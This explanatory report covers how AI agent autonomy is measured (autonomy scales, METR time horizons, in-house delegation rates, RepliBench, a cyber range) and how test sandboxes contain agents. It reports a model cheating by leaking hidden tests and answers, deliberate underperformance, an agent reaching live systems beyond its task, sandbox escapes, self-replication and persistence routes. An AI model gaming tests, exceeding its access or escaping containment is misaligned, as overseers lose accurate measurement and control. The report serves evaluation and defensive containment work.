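- *independence from intervention*, how rarely a person has to step in;
- *independence from oversight*, how rarely a person has to watch or review.

They plot the eight values on a radar chart, so that a reader can compare two systems by their shapes.

OpenAI's "automated research intern" is a single target rather than a level on a scale. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI defines it as a system that, under human direction, performs well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. This definition specifies the length of the tasks and who chooses the goal, but not the amount of direction, so a system that needed a hint every hour could still qualify.

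### One task under each scheme

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its booking service to a new database, a job that would take a skilled engineer three working days. The agent gets a half-page request and works in a sandbox for 30 hours. At hour 4 it asks to install a software package, and an engineer approves. She reads the log every few hours, and at hour 17 she sees that the agent keeps failing the same test. She sends it an unrequested hint that the old database stores local times. At hour 29 the agent asks for approval to submit the finished work, and she gives it.

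The classifications below involve some judgement, and another tester could reasonably move several of the INSYTE values by one.

| Scheme | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ALFUS | Complex mission, simple environment, fairly high independence | Many dependent steps, but in a closed copy of the service, with three human contacts |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 3, consultant | The approvals fit level 4, but an unrequested hint is advice |
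| INSYTE | Underspecification 5, adaptiveness 3, breadth 2, depth 3, diversity 2, dynamism 0, intervention 3, oversight 1 | The engineer rarely stepped in but checked regularly |
| Epoch AI and Anthropic's index | Level 4, leads | Level 4 allows a human to correct and approve |
| OpenAI's research intern | Fits in length and direction | The task is well defined, although it is engineering and not research |

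The hint produces the clearest difference between the two scales. It lowers the agent by one level on Feng and colleagues' scale but doesn't change its level on Epoch AI's, where correction is a normal part of level 4. If the agent had been stuck and asked for help, a tester could have counted this as an obstacle and kept the agent at level 4 on both scales. Readers can therefore learn little from the label "level 4 agent" unless the report names the scale.

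An observer, the top role on the user-role ladder, may watch the log continuously, because watching does not change what the agent does. In INSYTE, an agent that requires continuous monitoring scores 0 for independence from oversight. The same agent could therefore be at the top of the ladder and at the bottom of an INSYTE axis. The two schemes conflict less than this suggests, because the ladder describes the user's influence on the work, while INSYTE also describes how much human attention the work requires.

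The length of the prompt could also change the result. If the half-page request had been a twelve-page plan, the run would look more like level 3 on Epoch AI's ladder, where the AI does large parts of the work under close direction, even if every later message stayed the same.

None of these schemes can establish whether the agent would have finished without the hint. It might have found the time-zone fault at hour 18 or never. To find out, testers have to run the task again without help, several times if possible. None of the schemes has an axis for obtaining resources, and only INSYTE's adaptiveness axis relates to self-improvement. A headline could report the "three days" of the engineer's time, the 30 hours the agent ran, or the 13 hours at most that it worked without hearing from anyone.

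### Whether a single scale is enough

Porter and colleagues think rating autonomy on a single scale is misleading. The car industry uses terms like "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" to get round regulatory uncertainty about the definition of Level 3. A Level 3 car has a human ready to take over, while a Level 3 ship, under one maritime scheme, has none. A low number can also make a system sound safe even though its surroundings are unpredictable and its designers specified very little. Names can mislead too. Calling a Level 2 car's system "Autopilot" made users believe it was safer than it was.

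The person in charge of a gate must decide whether a system passes to the next stage or stays where it is, and a profile of eight numbers does not determine which. Six levels on eight axes allow 6⁸ combinations, about 1.7 million. If the rule leaves people to judge each combination individually, a developer in a hurry can probably find an axis on which the system looks good.

Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate* that a gate could use. A third party would test the agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, for one set of technical specifications and one environment. A new tool or environment would require renewal. Tying the level to a particular setting answers part of the objection, because it removes the need to compare a car with a ship.

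The ladder from Feng and colleagues doesn't fully settle what counts as independence. In their example, two agents try to earn money. One succeeds alone, and the other succeeds only after a user gives a simple approval. The ladder puts them a level apart, though they note that the risks are similar. A gate that admitted level 4 and excluded level 5 would separate the two agents for no good reason.

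The rule can still be simple without a single scale. The gate can set a ceiling on each of the few axes that matter for the next stage, and hold the system back if it exceeds any of them. Averaging the axes would be a mistake, because a quiet test environment could then make up for a lack of oversight, and the system loses that quiet environment in the next stage. Porter and colleagues had sixteen people try INSYTE and assessed whether it was usable and useful, but it is still unknown whether gates built on it lead to better decisions.

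### When an agent does something nobody asked for

As the US agencies use the term, an uninstructed action is one that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. Such an action is, by itself, weak evidence that the agent has a goal of its own, because an agent that persists with its assigned task also takes steps that nobody asked for. It takes more of them when it has more freedom to choose its method.

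The booking agent might connect to the company's live database to look for realistic records that would get it past the failing test, which would make the connection an unexpected means to the assigned end. It might also connect because the request included "make sure no bookings get lost" and it took this to cover the live bookings. Porter and colleagues observe that underspecification leaves the model to infer its own intended function, and it can infer wrongly. Or the agent may seek access to live systems whatever its task is.

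Testers can separate these explanations by changing the situation. They can put realistic records in the sandbox, and if the agent stops trying to connect, it was probably after the records. They can also reword the request to check whether the agent misunderstood it. If the agent keeps trying to connect during unrelated tasks, and even when the attempts slow it down or lower its score, a goal of its own becomes a more plausible explanation. A habit that training happened to reward could produce the same pattern, so "persistent tendency" is the safer description.

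Feng and colleagues use "intention" broadly, for whatever prompts an action, and Porter and colleagues take no position on whether AI systems are literally intelligent. Testers can also leave open whether a system literally has intentions or intelligence. Whatever the explanation for the connection to the live database, the database is equally exposed, so the controls have to block the connection. The explanation does matter for fixing the system, because clearer instructions will do little about a tendency that appears in every task.

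### What a test report should record

If a report contains the following facts, its readers can apply whichever scheme they prefer:

- the full prompt, who wrote it, and how often testers revised it after seeing the agent attempt the task;
- the harness, with any part that somebody wrote or adjusted for this task;
- who chose the goal and who chose the method;
- every message the agent received during the run, with its time, and whether the agent had asked for it;
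- whether each message contained information or only permission, and whether it came from a person or another model;
- the longest period between messages, beside the total running time and the time a skilled person would need;
- who watched the run, how often, and what they could have done to change it;
- the number of attempts, including abandoned ones, and how somebody chose the one in the report;
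- who checked the answer, and whether the agent could try again after hearing the verdict;
- the accounts, money and computing power the agent had at the start, what it obtained later, and any changes it made to itself;
- the results of the same task with no help at all, or a statement that nobody ran it.

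## Measuring how far a system can work alone

Once testers decide which kinds of help count as human input, they can measure the length and difficulty of the tasks an agent completes without that help. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is easy to misread.

### How the time horizon works

An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), with 50% as the usual rate. At that rate, an agent with a horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The agent may need much less time, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

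METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. *Time people on each task.* Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task counts as a four-hour task, because the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8 is 4. If there are no reliable times, METR uses an estimate.
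2. *Set up the agent.* Testers choose a harness and fix spurious failures on a small development set of tasks.
3. *Run it repeatedly.* The agent makes six independent attempts at each task in a larger, separate set, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers then look for runs in which it cheated or had too small a budget.
4. *Fit a curve.* A logistic curve gives the probability of success for each task length.

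The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

t = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. For 80% success, ln(0.8 / 0.2) is about 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31. Four hours halved 2.31 times is about 48 minutes. The same curve predicts these success rates:

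| Task length | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

It would therefore be correct to call this agent either a four-hour system or a 48-minute system. Its 99% horizon would be about 71 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

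The choice of curve matters more as the required reliability rises. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simpler model in which the agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so that p = 2^(−t/h). With the same 50% horizon of 4 hours, the 80% horizon under this model is 77 minutes and the 99% horizon is about three and a half minutes. If a gate requires high reliability, testers should run many tasks of the relevant length and count the failures, instead of relying on a curve fitted mostly to tasks of other lengths.

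A 50% success rate can also combine tasks the agent always completes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tester who knows which kind of task the agent will face can often predict its success better than one who relies on the horizon.

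### How good the human times are

Every time horizon depends on how long people take to complete the tasks, and METR thinks the times it uses are probably too long. Its contractors start each task with little context, and a professional who already knows the codebase would finish sooner. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire.

METR's estimates also err in the other direction because they average only the successful human attempts, so someone who worked for ten hours and gave up has no effect on the result. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The rate of improvement was much more stable, with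 the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation.

An error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend, so it matters little for forecasting AI progress. But it can still lead to the wrong decision at a gate, where somebody has to judge whether a particular system is above or below a fixed level.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's public data on 228 tasks, found that the time a task takes humans is generally a good guide to its difficulty for AI. The exception is tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty for AI hardly rises with length. An agent that can do the two-minute tasks can probably do many of the half-hour ones, so a small gain in skill could greatly lengthen its measured time horizon.

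### Recent values and the 16-hour limit

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023 and that GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was about 4 hours.

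The warning reflects a shortage of hard tasks. To locate a horizon, testers need some tasks that the agent can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left little to mark the upper end of its horizon, and the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for the very long tasks are more often guesses.

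A few long tasks may not be enough to distinguish two agents, even when one has twice the horizon of the other. Suppose a suite contains five 16-hour tasks, and one agent has a horizon of 20 hours and another 40 hours. With a slope of 0.6, the first should succeed in about 55% of attempts at these tasks and the second in about 69%. Six runs per task give 30 attempts, but agents tend to pass or fail a given task consistently. The comparison therefore comes down to roughly 2.7 tasks solved against 3.4, a difference that one faulty task could erase.

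METR excludes models with results above 16 hours from its trend line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, follows the same rule. A result above this limit is best read as "at least 16 hours".

METR has since extended its tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in a post whose title describes research-related capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. But in one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations for METR's own researchers to score, and the researchers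 considered none of the evaluations useful.

### How the treatment of cheating decides a score

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

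The same runs produced very different horizons depending on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Each of these figures has a problem. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

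METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's *Critical* threshold for AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

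A tester in this position should ideally close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. Until then, the report should give all three figures, and which one to use can depend on the decision. Someone deciding whether to give the agent real work should look at the lowest figure, since the agent can't rely on a stolen answer key when a job doesn't have one. The highest figure should be taken seriously when deciding how strongly to contain the agent, because containment has to withstand its ability to get at hidden files.

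### How often people have to step in

METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score them automatically. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, emphasises how much they differ from ordinary work, since the agent doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and seldom faces serious consequences for a mistake. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers. That seems too strong a verdict on the measure itself, which does distinguish weak agents from strong ones. But the differences he lists are a good reason to want evidence from real work as well.

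Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes data that OpenAI published in September 2026 about its own research staff. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. This rate covers only successful tasks, so it has to be read alongside the overall success rate. If agents complete 50 of 100 tasks but need help with 26 of those 50, their unaided success rate is 24%. Reporting only the 50% success rate would make them look about twice as independent as they are.

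The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the unaided rate directly:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35% of tasks that involved launching one and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

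These rates allow a rough comparison with METR's measure. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges and fitting METR's curve to the October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. Both figures are far below the four hours that METR's tasks gave for Mythos Preview months earlier.

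Part of this gap, which Naam takes as proof that the benchmark charts are badly misleading, comes from how the two sources measure hours. METR counts the hours a person new to the project would need, and Naam himself reports an estimate that an expert in the field might need as little as a tenth of that time. An hour in OpenAI's data may therefore contain much more work than an hour in METR's. The rest of the gap probably reflects the messiness of real work. For containment, the benchmark figure is the safer guide because it is closer to what the agent can do under favorable conditions. The workplace figure is better for judging how much work the agent can reliably do unsupervised.

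### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's index instead measures how much of the company's research and development Claude "leads", which is level 4 on Epoch AI's ladder. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This increase combines a change in the model with a change in how engineers use it. If engineers learn to trust the model and give it whole tasks, the share rises even if the model stays the same.

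OpenAI's rates have a related weakness. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports the company's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The rates understate the improvement if staff now delegate harder work, and overstate it if staff have learned to avoid delegating what agents do badly.

Both companies' own staff chose the records, designed the method and decided what to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation. METR provided a partial check at Anthropic, where it spent 11 weeks examining internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.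 Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. The study measured the pace of research rather than how far the AI can work alone, and that pace can double even if a person is directing every agent closely.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) independently tested the quality of research done by AI agents. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be overly critical of someone else's answer to their question. Still, the result agrees with METR's finding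 about AI-designed evaluations, and in both cases an automatic check that the code ran would have missed the problem.

### Component tests and the network range

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether an agent could keep running without its operator. Its *RepliBench* (2025) breaks self-replication into parts: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of a secured system, starting a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families. It tests the parts separately so that evaluators don't have to let an agent attempt the whole sequence for real.

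The best model in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, or on 9 counting only the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so that conclusion may not apply to current systems.

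The scores can also be much higher than an agent's success rate on a single attempt, because a family's score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time will score above 50%. This is a reasonable way to score a dangerous ability, since an agent that can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once.

Testers cannot reliably calculate overall risk from component scores. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four necessary parts would complete all four on the first try about 13% of the time, if the parts were independent. In practice, it might retry a part that failed, which would raise the figure, or find that the parts don't fit together, which would lower it. Testers therefore also need tasks that run from beginning to end.

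For hacking, the institute built a *network range*, an imitation company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that the average number of steps completed on a fixed budget rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run reached step 22 of 32. The institute estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours to get that far and 14 for the whole attack, so the later steps were harder. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

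Counting steps records partial progress, whereas a pass-or-fail score would have been zero for every model until April. The range had no active defenders, however, so finishing it does not show that an agent could break into a well-guarded company.

### Elicitation

All these scores depend on elicitation, most obviously on which tools the agent is given. An agent that can't run the large program it is editing may fail to fix a bug that it could have fixed in minutes with a debugger, and the failure will look like a lack of skill.

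An agent's budget of *tokens*, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, also has a large effect on its results. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on the network range by up to 59%, and the institute saw no sign of a plateau. Whoever runs the agent can get this gain by spending more money, without special expertise.

METR has tried to measure the effect of money directly with an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The first trial, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Careful checking showed that GPT-5's apparent gains were noise,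 while Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5%. A larger budget therefore helps only some agents, and testers can't know which ones without trying it.

The number of attempts affects the score, as with the ten-attempt scores above, so a report should give the success rate for a single attempt alongside any combined figure.

Elicitation errors mostly lower the score. An agent that succeeds under fair conditions has the ability, but a failure may be due to the harness, the budget, a refusal, an unclear instruction, or deliberate underperformance. A weak set-up will therefore make a system look safer than it is. The developer or a customer may also give the unchanged model a better harness months after the test.

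To avoid underestimating a system, testers can read the failed runs and sort them by cause, which often reveals that a missing tool or a misleading error message accounts for many failures. They can also raise the budget until the score stops rising. If it is still rising when the money runs out, they should report the result as a lower bound. Testers can also overestimate a system if they keep adjusting the prompt on the same tasks they use to score it. METR guards against this with a separate development set, and even a team with only twenty tasks should set aside a few for adjusting the prompt.

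## Building a test environment that contains the system

Good elicitation makes containment harder, because strong tools, a large budget and many attempts also help an agent that tries to get around the test's limits. The environment has to contain an agent that may be more capable than its testers expected.

A coding agent might have to update a company's payroll program that depends on old versions of several *packages*, ready-made pieces of software that programmers normally download from a public index. The agent must install newer versions and get the program working again, but it doesn't need access to the open web or real salary data.

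### Modelling what the agent could misuse

*Threat modelling* means working out what could go wrong before choosing controls. In ordinary security the exercise usually starts from an outside attacker. Here it starts from the agent and from everything the testers are about to hand it. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave interim advice on this in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre wants organisations to ask first how much autonomy a system needs, and then to go through its prompts, tools, networks and reachable services. For the payroll agent, the result might look like this:

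| What the agent gets | What could go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A command line | It starts programs that outlast the task or exhaust the machine. | Limits on time, memory and disk, enforced from outside |
| A source of packages | It reaches other systems through the source, or leaves messages there for other agents. | A read-only copy, separate for each run |
| Payroll records | It discloses or alters salaries. | Invented records |
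| Access to the company's code | It changes code outside its task. | One copy of one program, with no login to the original |
| A folder for finished work | It leaves faulty or harmful code for whoever opens the files. | A scan and a review before anyone uses them |

The exercise should also cover agents that help run the test, for example by preparing tasks or reviewing results. Lu points out that these agents can behave unsafely too, so they should not be trusted just because of their role.

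A prompt instruction that forbids internet access does not belong in the right-hand column. The NCSC warns against relying only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because an agent may bypass them. Propensity tests add another reason, because their purpose may be to find out whether the agent obeys the instruction.

### Keeping the model apart from its tools

The software that executes an agent's commands can run on a different computer from the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built its open-source evaluation framework, Inspect, around that separation. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect runs outside the sandbox. It reads the model's request, sends the command to the sandbox, and passes the output back to the model.

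Testers can therefore keep the model's weights, the scoring code and the expected answers on machines that the agent's commands cannot reach. The separation is not perfect, because output from the sandbox still travels back to Inspect. UK AISI expects that agents may in future try to attack Inspect through this output, and is working on defences.

The toolkit classifies isolation along three axes, which testers can set separately. *Tooling* isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. *Host* isolation protects the machine on which the sandbox runs, and *network* isolation controls contact with other systems. The payroll agent has to run whatever code it writes, so its tooling isolation must be loose and the other two strict. UK AISI wants the senior person responsible for each evaluation to agree on the levels with the technical lead.

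Three plugins put this into practice. One sets up groups of containers on a single machine, another uses Kubernetes to manage containers across many machines, and a third provides virtual machines for high-risk tests. UK AISI says it has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's testing centre adopt these tools. Using Inspect does not guarantee isolation, because it also has a "local" setting that runs the agent's commands in the same file system as the evaluation software. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* permits this setting only if the whole evaluation is already inside another sandbox. Someone judging a test should ask which setting the testers used.

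### Containers, virtual machines and separate hardware

A *container* gives a program its own view of files and network connections, but it shares the host's *kernel*, the central part of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel can therefore expose the host and every other container on it. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. For this reason, Docker's *Isolation layers* describes how the software company runs each coding agent in a *microVM*, a lightweight virtual machine. The agent would then have to get past the *hypervisor*, the program that keeps virtual machines apart. With separate hardware, the agent doesn't share a processor or disk either, though any cable to another computer still needs a control.

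The course notes *Sandboxing Agent Code* (2026) recommend containers for ordinary, short tasks where a shared kernel is acceptable. The recommended container has no network access, a read-only file system and no special privileges. It can access one folder for input and another for output, but not the user's home folder, stored credentials or the controls of the container software. For an agent with strong hacking skills or reduced safeguards, a virtual machine seems the sensible minimum. Separate hardware is easiest to justify when the task is to break out of a sandbox.

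Stronger isolation generally reduces performance. *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*, by manveerc, notes this for each step up a five-level scale that begins with containers. How much the slowdown matters depends on the tasks. Suppose a virtual machine takes a minute longer to start than a container. Over 1,000 runs, that adds about 17 hours of machine time, or 20 minutes of waiting if 50 runs go on at once. The extra minute adds 50% to a two-minute task but is hardly noticeable in a ten-hour one. Long runs also carry more risk, so the tasks that most need the stronger boundary are the ones it delays least relative to their length.

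A virtual machine can also make the test more realistic. Because it has its own kernel, the agent can have administrator privileges, as it might on a real server, whereas a properly locked-down container denies it those privileges.

### Network, credentials and data

The safest network rule blocks all connections except those on a named list, called an *allowlist*. The US agencies' first preparation practice is to use a strict allowlist and route permitted traffic through a monitored *gateway*, a server that forwards and records approved connections.

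Control over who can change the list is as important as its contents. In the system that METR uses for high-risk evaluations, a task cannot grant itself internet access. If a task requests internet access but the settings for the whole set of tests allow none, the system does not start. Testers can allow access to a named host, such as a package index, without allowing access to anything in METR's own cluster. Allowing a host by name is still coarse, because the same host may accept uploads as well as downloads. The NCSC therefore suggests *service-aware proxies*, gateways that can distinguish between kinds of request.

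Testers should also check that the rule works, because the same setting can have different effects on different platforms. METR warns that its guarantees for one platform do not carry over to others, and tells users to verify the isolation before relying on it. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with a partner, although the models' prompt described an offline simulation.

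Credentials should be restricted as tightly as network connections. The NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, with short-lived credentials that cover only the task. Expiry alone gives little protection, since an agent can do a lot in an hour with a password that gives access to everything. A *credential proxy* goes further by keeping the secret outside the sandbox and adding it to approved requests. The agent never holds the secret, but it can still misuse whatever those requests allow.

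Testers should destroy each machine after one run and build the next from a known image. This prevents files and saved instructions from carrying over to the next run. It also improves the measurement, because repeated runs are closer to independent attempts.

Artificial data protects real people if the other controls fail, but it is hard to make well. Real payroll records contain employees with two contracts, misspelt names and payments that somebody corrected by hand. A program that works on tidy invented records may fail on real ones, and an agent may infer from the tidiness that it is being tested. Testers can reproduce the oddities without copying the real values, but this takes staff time.

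The main costs of each choice are as follows.

| Choice | Speed | Realism | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Starts quickly | Restricts low-level work on the system | Many runs fit on one machine |
| Virtual machine | Starts more slowly | Can behave like a whole server | Fewer runs per machine |
| Separate hardware | Slow to reset, with few runs at once | Closest to a physical server | Equipment and staff to run it |
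| Allowlist and gateway | Runs fail or wait when a needed service is missing | No open web | Regular maintenance and patching |
| Short-lived credentials | Long runs may stop for renewal | Close to good practice in companies | Mostly set-up work |
| Single-use machines | A rebuild before every run | None of the clutter of a long-used system | More computing, plus storage for records |
| Artificial data | Preparation before the first run | May lack the oddities of real records | Staff time |

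Renting machines can reduce the cost. Meridian Labs' software package *Inspect Sandboxes* lets a team run many Inspect tests at once on a cloud provider's machines without owning a cluster. The team then depends on the provider for part of the boundary that contains the system.

### Nested containment

Lu calls the sandbox and the outer boundary around it *nested containment*. Her design places the monitoring, the records and the controls that permit or block actions between the two, where no agent can change them. The outer boundary has no route to the internet, so testers of the payroll agent can remove the step in which a person approves each new package and see what the agent installs when nobody checks.

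The benefit of a second boundary depends on whether both can fail for the same reason. Suppose the inner boundary fails in 1 run out of 10 and the outer one in 1 out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail in about 1 run out of 10,000. But if both boundaries are containers on the same kernel, a single flaw may open both, so the two rates can't simply be multiplied. The same is true if one administrator's password controls both. A virtual machine on a network with no outside connection is a better combination because its two boundaries rely on different mechanisms.

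### The independent verifier

A boundary shown in a diagram can be missing from the actual machines. Lu therefore proposes an *independent verifier*, a person or program that checks whether a safety control works as intended. If testers consider an action acceptable because the agent has no access to live systems, the verifier checks whether the agent does in fact lack that access. It uses records from the run and, where these are not enough, further tests. Neither the agents nor the software under examination may alter its criteria or evidence. A verifier that relied on the sandbox's own list of open connections would break this rule.

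Lu argues that a simple program can check on a far more capable agent because checking a specific safety condition can be easier than solving the agent's task. A skilled engineer may need days to update the payroll program, but checking whether the agent's machine can reach an outside server takes seconds and requires no knowledge of payroll. Similarly, a firewall can block a connection regardless of why the agent is trying to make it.

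This works for conditions that testers can state exactly but, as Lu concedes, not for every safety property. Checking whether the new payroll code contains a subtle trap, for example, may be harder than writing code without one. For actions that need judgement, Lu adds *diverse supervisors*, people or AI systems that assess a proposed action from different angles before the controls permit it. Using them takes time and money. They can also all make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that an action is safe.

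Verification also takes time, and testers have to repeat it whenever they change the relevant configuration. A successful check covers only the conditions on the list. Lu hopes that teams will share tested infrastructure so that testers only have to check what is different in each new evaluation, but researchers don't yet know how much of an earlier result carries over.

### What government agencies recommend before a run

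The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which is responsible for the country's cyber security guidance, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. It covers tests of an AI system's hacking ability and tests of systems meant for cyber defence, especially where the agent can run code or use credentials, or where testers have reduced the model's safeguards. Systems in ordinary use are outside its scope. ASD recommends four main actions:

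- model how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
- limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly;
- test the emergency shutdown, and make sure operators can isolate systems;
- fix vulnerabilities, and apply the lessons of incidents and evaluations to later tests.

Like the NCSC, ASD cautions against relying only on prompts or built-in safeguards. It writes mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, which makes sense because a technical team may not have the authority to delay a run. ASD uses "testing harness" more broadly than usual, to include the controls, monitoring and infrastructure around the test.

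In the United States, the first two practices in the document that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October cover preparation. In Practice 1, on technical controls, the agencies recommend an allowlist, single-use infrastructure where possible, and access limited to what the task needs. They also say developers should find and restrict every means by which an agent's work could continue or restart after the run, known as *persistence*. They emphasize two channels, copying the model's weights and running the model where nobody monitors it. Keeping the model separate from its tools helps with both.

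The National Law Review reports that the agencies want developers to assume, when designing controls, that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Developers should therefore have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies would allow AI systems to be used for this testing only where an action outside their instructions could not harm critical systems.

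Practice 2 is to define a scale of severity, so that staff know in advance which events are serious, and to run drills. It also includes a channel for outsiders to report problems. The channel is cheap and easy to forget, but an affected company may notice an escaped agent before the developer does.

### Whether sandboxing is enough

Some people in the security industry blame the failures of 2026 on poor workmanship. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, argues that OpenAI's agents got out because their sandbox was badly built, and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. The opposing view is that a capable agent will eventually find a flaw in any environment useful enough to test it, because such environments contain complicated software with undiscovered flaws, and the agent can look for them over many runs.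 If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape, 1,000 independent runs would give a 63% chance of at least one.

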